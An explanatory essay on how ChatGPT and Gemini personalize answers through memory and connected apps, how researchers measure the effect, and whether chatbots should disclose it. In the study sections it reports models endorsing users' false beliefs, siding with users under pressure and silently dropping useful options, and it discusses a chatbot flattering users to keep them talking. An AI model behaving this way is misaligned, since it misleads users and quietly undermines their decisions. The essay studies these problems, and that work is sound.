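# Should AI systems disclose how personalization changed their answers?

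## How personal information reaches a chatbot's answer

Personalization means changing an AI assistant's answer based on information about the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini personalize answers by keeping notes on earlier conversations and, with permission, searching a user's email, photos and files. As a result, two people who type the same question can get different answers without knowing it.

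OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, describes a user who asked what to buy to use TTL, a kind of automatic flash control, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist of flashes, triggers and cables, and left the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and two flash models, recommended a particular trigger, and warned that probably no single trigger would work with both flashes. The checklist is a default answer, meaning one given without any personal information, and the specific recommendation is a tailored answer.

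Disclosure means telling or showing the user that an answer was personalized, what the personalization was based on, or what it changed. It can take four forms. A system can name the personal information behind an answer, as ChatGPT's Sources panel does when it lists past chats or emails under a reply. It can show the traits it has inferred about the user, such as a guess at their occupation. It can show the default answer beside the personalized one. Or it can tell the user that a topic is contested, meaning that informed people disagree about it because of values or unsettled evidence, and that personalization may have affected the answer. How well each form can work depends partly on how the information got into the answer.

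### One model, different text

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The same version of a model uses the same parameters for every user, so if two users ask the same question and get different answers, the difference comes from chance or from other text the model received with the question.

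The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Let *s* stand for the developer's standing instructions, *u* for text about the user, *q* for the question and *y* for an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The probability of that answer is

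P(*y* | *s*, *u*, *q*) = P(*y*₁ | *s*, *u*, *q*) × P(*y*₂ | *s*, *u*, *q*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *s*, *u*, *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and engineers say the model conditions on whatever is to the right of it. Since *u* appears in every factor, one extra sentence about the user can change the whole reply, from the tone of the opening line to the product recommended at the end. A default answer comes from the same expression without *u*. The software ordinarily writes the personalized answer directly rather than adjusting a neutral one, so for most questions a default answer exists only if someone runs the model a second time.

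Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so a person who asks the same question twice will get somewhat different replies. The effect of personalization is the difference between tailored and default answers that exceeds this random variation.

Personalization is different from training on user data, though people often confuse the two. When a company trains a model on its users' chats, it changes the parameters that all users share. The memory features of ChatGPT and Gemini instead add information about the user to the model's input.

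### Five routes

Custom instructions are the simplest route. The user writes down what the assistant should know and how it should respond, and the text applies to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limits as 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, and compares the effect to that of a system message, the standing instructions that a developer sends to a model along with a conversation. Gemini's equivalent is called "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions.

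Saved memories are short notes that ChatGPT stores separately from the chats they came from. OpenAI introduced them in April 2024. At first, ChatGPT saved them in response to strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also save details without being asked, where that behaviour is available.

Summaries of past chats need no such cue. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that uses a user's conversations to write a description of the user. OpenAI released a much-expanded version in June 2026. The process also updates what it has written. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went. Gemini similarly uses what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights" from past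 chats. As a result, the model can receive sentences about a user that the user never typed.

Files and connected apps bring in material that the user may never have discussed with the assistant. ChatGPT can draw on files stored in the user's Library and on apps such as Gmail. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Google Photos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping.

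Finally, the question itself (*q* in the notation above) can carry personal information just as *u* does, without anything being stored. If someone asks about back pain and mentions that they row, the model conditions on that detail and may well discuss rowing technique. It also conditions on dialect, spelling and vocabulary, whether or not the writer meant to convey anything by them. No memory setting stops the model from using what is in the question or in earlier messages in the same conversation. Google warns that if a user turns Personal Intelligence off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts as context.

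Chatbots can also use a few background signals besides these five. By default, Gemini uses the user's general area, which it gets from their IP address (the network address of their connection) or from the home and work addresses in their Google account. ChatGPT may use the name on the user's account when its chat-history setting is on.

The same fact can reach an answer in several ways at once, which makes it harder to remove. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT leaves any separate saved memory in place, and OpenAI tells users who want to remove information to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. Google likewise tells users to delete the chats that contain the information and disconnect the app that holds it, because either could supply it again.

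### From stored text to answer

Custom instructions are short enough to include every time. A decade of email is not. Each model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can take in at once, and although the window of Gemini 3 held a million tokens, Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of the system, says that a user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Something has to choose. Google's name for the technique is "context packing", and its example is a request for restaurants near the user's hotel on an upcoming trip. In outline, the system works like this:

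1. It separates general questions from those that call for personal information. General questions skip the remaining searches and get a faster answer.
2. For a personal question, the model issues searches over the user's data. Here it looks through recent emails for the trip, and through past restaurant reservations for signs of what the user likes.
3. The system condenses or selects from what the searches return and puts the result into the model's working memory, where the question already is.
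4. The model generates an answer conditioned on all of it.

Part of the search uses dense retrieval, in which software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the query too, and fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. A search for "hotel" can therefore turn up an email that mentions only a "guesthouse", but it can also turn up something that merely resembles the topic.

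OpenAI's help pages are less detailed. They say that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response but looks for context when this is likely to improve the answer, and that ChatGPT determines what is relevant. They also say that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", and compare this to custom instructions. This suggests that OpenAI, much like Google, places selected text alongside the question.

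Personal information can also affect an answer indirectly. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may use remembered details to write the search query. OpenAI gives the example of a restaurant search refined by location or dietary preference. The model then answers from the pages the query returns, so a remembered diet could determine which restaurants it considers, even if the answer never mentions the diet.

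### Stated or inferred, requested or not

A chatbot can use personal information that the user stated or that the system inferred. Google's business version of Gemini has both kinds. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a profile in which users enter their name, role and industry, while the software infers their location and stylistic preferences from recent conversations. In 2025, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* made a similar distinction between memories that the user has asked for and "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats".

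In practice, systems combine what users state with what they infer. OpenAI lists "I live near San Francisco" as an example of an implicit preference. The user stated the location, and the system infers that they want local options. The inference in the Singapore note is subtler. The user said they were going, and the system inferred from the calendar that they went, which would be false if the trip fell through. Venkatachary lists several errors of this type in Personal Intelligence, where accurate records lead to wrong conclusions. Gemini might take a receipt for heavy metal tickets as evidence of the user's own taste, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It might recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left.

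Users may or may not ask for personalization, whether they stated the information it uses or the chatbot inferred it. A person who asks Gemini for "new content ideas based on my interests", an example from Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, is requesting it, although Gemini may have inferred the interests. Someone who once told ChatGPT that they are vegetarian might ask for help with meals months later without asking it to use that fact. OpenAI counts a vegetarian menu here as a success, and most vegetarians would presumably agree. But unrequested personalization can also narrow an answer for no good reason, which Google calls "tunnel vision". In Venkatachary's example, a user with a marathon coming up asks what kind of socks to buy, and Gemini might assume they want only running socks.

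Venkatachary says the model is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. Google's privacy notice nevertheless warns that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize the experience.

### What is on by default

Custom instructions have no effect until the user writes some. By contrast, VentureBeat reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's use of past conversations was becoming the default for paying subscribers at launch, though OpenAI exempted people who had already opted out of memory. OpenAI released an improved version in June 2026, first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and the Free and Go plans due in the following weeks. It is off in ChatGPT for Healthcare and the regulated form of ChatGPT Enterprise unless an administrator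 makes it available.

ChatGPT can read a user's Google accounts only if the user has connected and authorized them. If Memory is also on, OpenAI says that eligible information from those accounts may help personalize ChatGPT, so a single permission can affect many later answers. Users can turn Memory off in settings, or choose an unpersonalized temporary chat for a single conversation. Turning Memory off does not delete past chats, and OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

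Gemini's settings are harder to follow because Google has renamed them. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* explains that "Personal Intelligence" first meant connecting Google apps but later came to cover all of Gemini's personalization, including the memory of past chats formerly called "Personal Context". The two parts have opposite defaults. Memory of past chats has been on unless the user opts out. It began reaching free users outside Europe in February 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026), and when it came to the UK in April, Google described it as on by default there too. Google's privacy notice gives consent as the legal basis for Memory under EU and UK data protection law. App connections are off until the user chooses which apps to link. After that, Personal Intelligence is on in every new chat unless the user switches it off for that chat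 or disconnects the apps.

Google changed these controls again in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) described a new page where users can read and edit what Gemini remembers about them, officially available to adult subscribers in the United States. A week later, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reported settings that let people keep their chat history while refusing its use for training. With these settings, due worldwide within weeks, history is off by default, though it is unclear whether this applies to people who already had it on. Gemini's Memory draws on saved chats, so it may have little or nothing to use if a user's history stays off.

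## What it means for personalization to change an answer

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings in an index fund, and ChatGPT, which has a saved memory that the user is cautious, advises against it. Whether the memory changed the advice depends on what ChatGPT would have written without it. Statisticians call this comparison counterfactual because ChatGPT never wrote one of the two answers being compared.

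*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), describes personalization as a shift in the probabilities of all the answers a model could give, known as its output distribution. Measuring that shift requires running the model many times.

### A difference between averages

To do this, a researcher picks a feature of the answer, *f*, that can be written as a number. It could be 1 if the answer recommends the fund and 0 if it does not, or it could be the number of options listed, or the salary the user should ask for. The effect of personalization on *f* is

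effect = E[*f*(*y*) | *s*, *u*, *q*] − E[*f*(*y*) | *s*, *q*]

E is the average over all the answers *y* the model might give. The developer's instructions are *s*, the text about the user is *u*, and the question is *q*. When *f* can only be 0 or 1, each average is the probability that *f* is 1.

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, define the effect of a user's inferred background in much the same way, as the average with the background minus the average without it. Their definition requires the experimenter to set the background while holding the meaning of the question fixed. Comparing the answers two real users received would not be enough, since they may also have worded the question differently. Because one text can't be subtracted from another, Jin and colleagues compare distributions of written answers instead. Choosing one feature of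 the answer to measure makes subtraction possible, but the result covers only that feature. A memory could remove a warning about fees without changing how likely the answer is to recommend the fund.

In an invented example, a researcher asks an AI system the index-fund question 20 times with the memory of the user's caution and 20 times without it. The system answers yes 5 times with the memory and 14 times without it. The memory therefore lowered the rate of yes answers from 70% to 25%, a drop of 45 percentage points.

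This difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If the 19 yeses and 21 noes were dealt at random into two groups of 20, the groups would differ at least this much about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01). The size of the effect is much less certain. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14 to 66 points.

A single pair of answers would have told the researcher very little. If the true rates of "yes" are 70% by default and 25% for the cautious user, one default answer and one tailored answer will agree 40% of the time, which hides the effect. In another 7.5% of cases, the tailored answer will be "yes" and the default "no", which wrongly suggests that personalization made "yes" more likely. Two default answers will also disagree 42% of the time, even though neither uses personal information.

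Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, make the same objection to single comparisons and offer a test that does not require choosing a feature in advance:

1. Sample several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed one.
2. Score how similar the answers are in meaning, using embeddings, both among the original answers and between the two groups.
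3. Measure how far apart those two sets of scores are.
4. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

The test ignores rewording, so "targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "we suggest targeted radiation therapy" should count as nearly the same answer. It detects only that the meaning shifted, so someone still has to read the answers to find out how. A negative result does not prove that the two distributions are identical.

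Even a well-measured effect leaves some doubt about whether personalization changed any one reply. In the savings example, 6 of the 20 default answers were also no. A cautious user who gets a no might have got one anyway, so the system could accurately disclose that the memory made this advice more likely, but not that the answer would otherwise have been yes.

### Form and substance

A change is material if it could reasonably alter what the user believes or decides. Not every statistically detectable change is material. With enough samples, a researcher could show that some remembered fact makes answers two words longer, but few users would want to hear about it. A material change can also be a good one. When ChatGPT recommended a flash trigger to suit the underwater photographer's own camera, the change was material and probably what the photographer wanted.

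One way to sort changes is by whether they affect an answer's form (tone, length, examples and reading level) or its substance (facts, options, advice and conclusions). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with how models should use memories, includes a test prompt that makes roughly this distinction. For factual questions, the prompt allows the model to personalize the framing or examples even if the core answer is the same for everyone. A more aggressive version also includes an instruction to tailor emphasis. Emphasis is harder to classify because an answer that opens with the risks of index funds and one that opens with the returns may contain identical facts and still lead people to different decisions.

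Simplifying an answer to suit a reader's level can change its substance as well as its form, for example by dropping a caveat from medical advice. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 low-risk medical questions. They rewrote each one to vary its language, its formality, and how much medical knowledge the writer seemed to have, while keeping the medical need the same, and put the resulting 4,320 prompts to five models. Medically trained reviewers checked a sample of 230 answers and found no factual errors. But when the wording suggested less medical knowledge, the answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. No stored memory was involved, since the cue was in the question itself. Someone who asks about a thyroid nodule in plain words could get an accurate answer that doesn't mention when to go back for a check, and they would have no easy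 way to notice the omission.

Simple language does not always cause this loss. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, experts rated materials on uncommon retinal conditions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Texts written at a seventh-grade level were not significantly less accurate or complete than texts with no specified level, although the experts often noted that the simpler ones omitted long-term monitoring. Part of the difference may be that these models were asked for simple language, whereas the models in MIRA picked up on the user's wording. Xu and colleagues also told the models to adapt their wording but keep the medical content fixed. This reduced the loss for most models, but the largest reductions were only about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen.

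Tone raises a similar problem. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. The study tested training rather than personalization, but it suggests that a friendlier style can come with worse content. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that the losses may come from retraining on different data rather than from warmth.

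*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal context made models more emotionally validating on open-ended questions. But on philosophy questions with known answers, eight of nine models agreed with users' mistakes about as often with personal context as without it, and the ninth did so less often. Personalization can therefore change an answer's tone without changing its facts. Labeling a change as "form" does not guarantee that the facts are the same, however, and the only way to find out is to compare the content of the personalized and unpersonalized answers.

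### Which default?

The formula subtracts an average "without" the personal information, and there are several ways to leave information out.

The most literal comparison is with a blank account, where the system knows nothing about the user. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close. This comparison is of little use for some questions, since the system can only guess what "my underwater photography setup" contains. For others, a blank account gives an answer that most people would not get. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models through an API, with no user history. When a prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the blank runs and 35% of the answers from users' accounts. Some of this gap may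 come from the apps' standing instructions, which the blank runs probably lacked, rather than from differences between users.

Another problem is that almost any conversation history may change the answer. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and added a high-stakes question at the end, such as what salary to ask for. The average answers for different demographic groups were much closer to one another than to the answer the model gave with no prior conversation. Someone who compares a user's answer with a blank account's could therefore attribute a shift to the user's age or gender when it comes from having talked to the chatbot about anything.

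Using the average answer across users as the baseline avoids this, because everyone in the comparison has a history. But it shows only whether this user is getting something unusual. If memory made a chatbot flatter all its users, each flattering answer would match the average and the effect would not show up. The average also depends on who uses the product, so a chatbot popular with programmers would have a baseline typical of answers to programmers. And the average may not match any real answer, as when half of users are told to buy a house and half are told to keep renting.

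The third option is to remove one cue and keep everything else about the user. This suits someone who wants to know whether a particular memory mattered, but it can miss the effect of information stored in two places. Suppose ChatGPT has both a saved memory that the user is cautious and an old chat about losing sleep over share prices. Deleting either one might not change the answer, because the other could still have the same effect. Each would look irrelevant even if together they determined the answer.

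Some cues cannot be removed from a question. Jin and colleagues give the example "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American football, which is brown, while "colour" suggests a black and white soccer ball. The word has to be spelled one way or the other, so a researcher can only swap the spellings and compare two tailored answers. Jin and colleagues suggest that a general answer would describe both balls.

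It is also hard to know what a cue stands for. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of signalling the same kind of user, including names, chat histories and outright statements. The gaps between groups varied with the method, and highly explicit cues produced stronger bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) argues that apparent "race" or "gender" effects are responses to particular signals, such as a name or a dialect. Removing a user's name therefore tests only the effect of the name, because other cues may still signal gender to the model.

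The blank account is still the best baseline for the broad question of how a system's knowledge of the user changed an answer, despite its faults. But it is not neutral, because default suggestions, such as Hinge and Bumble for dating, suit some people better than others. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, describes in more detail what appears to be the same field study of 800 users. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to four. When the researchers asked the model directly for dating apps, without any user history, it never named the specialized apps for queer or Black users. ChatGPT did suggest such an app to 14 of 77 queer users in their own accounts.

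Users seem aware of this. In a survey by the same researchers, Black respondents rated their worry about overly generic answers at 6.2 out of 10, against 4.8 for White respondents, and their worry about stereotyped answers at 6.4, against 3.6. The researchers call this a double bind, since turning personalization off increases the risk of generic answers and turning it on increases the risk of stereotyped ones. An interface that presented its default answer as the unbiased one would do these users a disservice.

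### How much real answers change

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how personalization changes answers. It compared replies to the same request from users with different names, using GPT-4o to look for patterns across millions of real requests so that staff did not have to read private chats. It found no difference in the overall quality of replies between names associated with different genders, races or ethnicities. GPT-4o rated differences as harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models.

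The 0.1% covers only harmful stereotypes, not every change to an answer. OpenAI also noticed occasional differences in tone, complexity and detail. Stories for users with female-sounding names, for example, more often had female protagonists. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race. A name is also a small part of what ChatGPT can now remember about a user.

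A survey by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use. Each of 1,200 Americans looked at 20 questions from a set of 60 and said whether they would want a personalized answer. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the definition respondents saw, which began "automatic customization not included or asked for in the prompt". Two thirds wanted a personalized answer about what to make for dinner, and 21% wanted one for help with Python code. Overall, respondents wanted personalization for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones.

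The field study, from April and May 2025, then measured how much the chatbots actually personalized their answers to seven of the survey's questions, using the share of each user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. By this measure, both chatbots generally personalized more than people wanted, but less than people wanted on cuisines and dating apps. The measure probably overstates personalization, because random variation would put some recommendations outside the top five even if a chatbot knew nothing about its users.

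Differences by race and gender were mostly too small to detect, though both chatbots gave men and women different haircut suggestions, and Gemini's credit card and neighbourhood suggestions also differed by gender. To see whether artificial tests would have predicted these results, the researchers added a statement of the user's identity to the prompt. GPT-4o mini, the model used in the ChatGPT half of the study, then recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and to 6% of White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 users. Prompts that state a person's race evidently predict poorly how chatbots respond in real accounts. The field study is also dated, because OpenAI has since greatly expanded ChatGPT's memory.

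Small differences between groups can also hide large ones between people. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, statistically significant salary gaps between the most different demographic groups averaged about $360. Between individual conversations, the recommended salary differed by up to $20,000, and the share of yeses on yes-or-no questions differed by up to 50 percentage points. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the models always picked the most probable token. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or job hunting, was the best predictor of these differences. The three models were fairly small and the test put a whole conversation directly before the question, so the figures may not carry over to a chatbot that retrieves a few old notes. But users would hardly expect a chat about travel to affect their salary advice, and a disclosure that mentioned only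 their age or gender would leave out that effect.

Personalization can change the answer even when a question has a correct one. In a study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, the model gave all four possible choices on one medical exam question across different users' accounts. The researchers picked questions that the model already answered inconsistently, so we can infer little about easy ones from this result.

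The largest measured effects come from a stress test called PRISK. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran 13 models with no personal information, with a user profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. They scored three things out of 100, and with both profile and memories the average score fell on each:

| What the score measures | Average fall, in points |
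|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 45.9 |
| Including the options useful to this user | 41.7 |
| Resisting pressure to side with the user | 61.7 |

The second row is the most relevant to disclosure. For each of 100 requests for advice, the researchers pooled the options that models had offered to many different users, about 20 per question, and marked which would be useful to each person. Without personal information, the models included about 81% of the useful options on average. With a profile and memories, they included about 40%. The omitted options would have helped that particular user, although a short list can be helpful in itself. The omissions also varied with traits such as gender, age and health. In a separate test, the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, and 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side.

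PRISK does not show how often this happens to real people. Its memories are synthetic, and it includes "bait" conversations close to the topic of the question to make the models more likely to personalize. Its profiles list ten attributes, including health and finances, which is more than many chatbots would have. Other models did most of the scoring, although human checkers agreed with them 84% to 90% of the time. Scores also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 on leaving out irrelevant details when given both kinds of information, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

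As a simple remedy, the researchers also had the model first consider whether it needed the profile and memories at all. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. The answers no longer looked personalized, but they still left out most of the options that had been missing before.

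## The argument for disclosure and the objections to it

A user whose chatbot left out half of the useful options cannot discover this by reading the answer. The case for disclosure starts from that problem and has four premises:

1. Personalization sometimes makes a material change to an answer.
2. Users often take the answer for the one that anyone would get.
3. Acting on that mistake can harm users, or give them a fair complaint even when it does no harm.
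4. Disclosure corrects the mistake at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, a chatbot should tell users when personalization materially changes an answer. It need not report every effect, however small, that personal information has on its answers, and several of the objections below are much stronger against a requirement to do so.

### Do users make the mistake, and does it matter?

The first premise is the easiest to defend because it needs to hold only in some cases, and the tests of salary advice and omitted options provide them. It is less clear how often ordinary users encounter changes that large. This affects the fourth premise, since a rare problem justifies fewer interruptions.

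The second premise has less evidence behind it. Some users know that chatbots tailor answers, but they may not notice it in a particular reply. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool that gathered research for him to bring only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field, AI and education, then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, which the tool filtered out for months. Colleagues kept emailing him papers it should have found, and he was flattered to be so well connected until he read the tool's memory file. This is one anecdote, but Illingworth had written the rule himself, and a user is less likely to notice the effect of a trait that the system inferred.

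The argument also works with a weaker second premise. Even if users have no view about what answers other people would get, they can't tell which of the answers they receive depend on personal information, so they don't know how much weight to give each one.

An invented example shows why the weight matters. A woman thinks it 60% likely that renting will cost her less than buying over ten years, and asks a chatbot. Without personal information, the chatbot says "renting" 70% of the time when renting really is cheaper and 30% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the answer "renting" should multiply her odds by 0.7/0.3:

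(0.6/0.4) × (0.7/0.3) = 3.5, or a probability of 78%

Now suppose the chatbot remembers that she prefers renting, and this makes it say "renting" 90% of the time when renting is cheaper and 80% of the time when it isn't. The same answer is now weak evidence:

(0.6/0.4) × (0.9/0.8) ≈ 1.7, or a probability of 63%

If she doesn't know about the memory, she will be 78% confident when she should be 63%, because she has in effect counted her own preference twice. This can happen even if the chatbot tells her nothing false.

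Personalization can also make an answer better evidence. If the chatbot instead remembers her rent, her savings and her city, it might say "renting" 90% of the time when renting is cheaper and only 10% of the time when it isn't. Her confidence should then rise to 93%, and if she took the answer for generic advice, she would trust it too little. She couldn't tell from a notice saying only that the answer was personalized whether personalization had made it better or worse evidence. She would need to know what information the chatbot had used.

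### Manipulation as hidden influence

Some philosophers think that hidden influence wrongs people even when they lose no money. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests but argue that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article on the subject, opens with journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

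Most personalization falls outside this definition. Recommending a flash trigger that fits the user's camera exploits no weakness, even if the user never learns where the recommendation came from. A shopping assistant would meet the definition if it inferred when a user felt lonely and chose those moments to suggest purchases. Because the definition requires the influence to be covert, telling the user about it seems to be a direct remedy.

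Critics reply that manipulation can be open. Someone who announces that they will sulk until you come to the party is still manipulating you. On one alternative account, manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the other person gets good reasons for it. A chatbot that flattered users to keep them talking would then be manipulative whether or not a notice appeared under its answers.

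A case from ride-hailing supports the critics. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports a whistleblower's allegation that one company's app charged people more for the same ride when their phone batteries were low. Disclosure helps people act differently only if they have an alternative, and a passenger who learned the reason for the fare would still need to get home.

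The four-premise argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it concerns a mistaken belief, which can mislead people whether or not anyone has manipulated them. But if the critics are right, disclosing a manipulative design does not make it acceptable.

### Human advisers

Doctors explain things differently to a frightened patient than to a colleague, and neither listener expects to be told about the difference. Teachers and shop assistants also adapt to the person they are talking to. It seems odd to hold a chatbot to a stricter rule, particularly since OpenAI has compared its models to "a high-integrity human assistant".

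Good human advisers, though, disclose many changes of substance because they give reasons for their advice. A trainer who says "with your knee, I'd swim instead of running" has told the client what the advice depends on. The changes advisers don't mention are mostly in tone and vocabulary. People object when a professional silently changes the substance, for instance by leaving out a surgical risk because the patient seems nervous. The comparison with human advisers therefore supports disclosing changes of substance and leaving changes of form unannounced.

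Close friends are a harder case, because a friend choosing a restaurant will skip the places you would hate and never mention them. But you asked the friend because they know you, and you have a fair idea of what they know. A chatbot may be relying on an old email or a guess about you that you have never seen. People also use chatbots as reference works. Someone who looks up a fact in a printed encyclopedia can assume that a neighbour's copy has the same entry, and may assume, without good reason, that a chatbot would also give the neighbour the same answer.

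### Consent and the missing neutral answer

Another objection is that users who switched memory on have agreed to tailored answers and can't complain about getting them. But many users never switched it on and have consented only by not opting out. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, notes that memory is on by default on every personal plan of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and ChatGPT and Gemini have similar defaults for past chats.

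Even users who deliberately choose personalization agree only to what they understand at the time. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that the default model would draw on more of a user's context. Someone who originally agreed to let ChatGPT keep short notes may not know how much the feature now does.

A user who lets a system use a fact may still not know whether it used that fact in a particular answer. A patient who lets a hospital keep records still expects the surgeon to mention that something in those records ruled out an operation. Consent is a stronger objection to disclosure when the user requests tailoring in the question itself. Someone who asks the system to "suggest a film I'd like" already expects a personalized answer, so there is little need to tell them that it was personalized. The objection is also stronger when a user tires of notices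 and turns them off. Patients may decline information, and there is no obvious reason why chatbot users shouldn't be able to do the same.

Some people object that personalization doesn't change anything, because there is no neutral default answer to change. Training, the developer's instructions and chance shape every reply, so they see no reason to single out personal information. But the argument for disclosure requires only that the personalized and default answers differ in a way the user would care about, even if neither is neutral.

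A chatbot might also have to mention influences other than personal information. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave, applies a similar rule to hidden instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on those models. If such an instruction materially changes a response, the model must not quietly follow it in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked the instruction as confidential. In one example, a developer allows only metric units and the user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't use miles before giving the figure in kilometres. A further reason to disclose the influence of personal information is that the user is often the only person who can tell whether the information is wrong or out of date.

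### Clutter and embarrassment

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argue that laws requiring disclosure mostly fail. People skip privacy policies and loan documents, or read them without understanding, and each new notice leaves less attention for the others. If a chatbot attached a personalization notice to every reply, its users would soon learn to ignore the notices.

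How serious this is depends on what triggers the notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives someone 1,000 personalized answers and 20 contain a material change. If every answer has a notice, 2% of the notices are worth reading. If the chatbot instead tries to flag only the material changes, catches 16 of the 20, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it shows 65 notices, and about a quarter are worth reading. That is much better, but 49 of the notices are still false alarms, and four material changes have no notice.

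The wording can help as well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly criticize standard forms that are separate from the decision. A chatbot can write "I've left out jobs with a lot of travel because you mentioned your young children" in its answer, where the user reads it with everything else and can reply that travel is fine. For longer explanations, OpenAI recommended in 2025 that the model give the key points first and a detailed record on request, though the passage was about the side effects of a model's advice and actions, not memory. None of this refutes Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who could fairly point out that earlier reformers also promised simpler and better-timed notices.

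Naming personal facts can also expose them to other people. A man who takes rilpivirine, an HIV drug, might ask a chatbot about heartburn tablets while his brother is looking at the screen. Omeprazole, a common heartburn medicine, can stop rilpivirine from working properly, so the chatbot must take his prescription into account. If it names rilpivirine, it may reveal his diagnosis. It could instead give a slightly less precise warning that omeprazole conflicts with "one of your medicines" and let him open the details in private.

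This solution works less well for inferences. "Based on your interests" is discreet but tells the user almost nothing, and a system that says "because you seem depressed" may hurt someone who never raised the subject. If a fact is too delicate to mention even in general terms, the developer has some reason to keep it out of the answer altogether, though the heartburn case shows this can't be an absolute rule.

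### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, beyond their specific instructions. The new version has a section called "Consider context carefully", which covers memories, past conversations, files and tool results.

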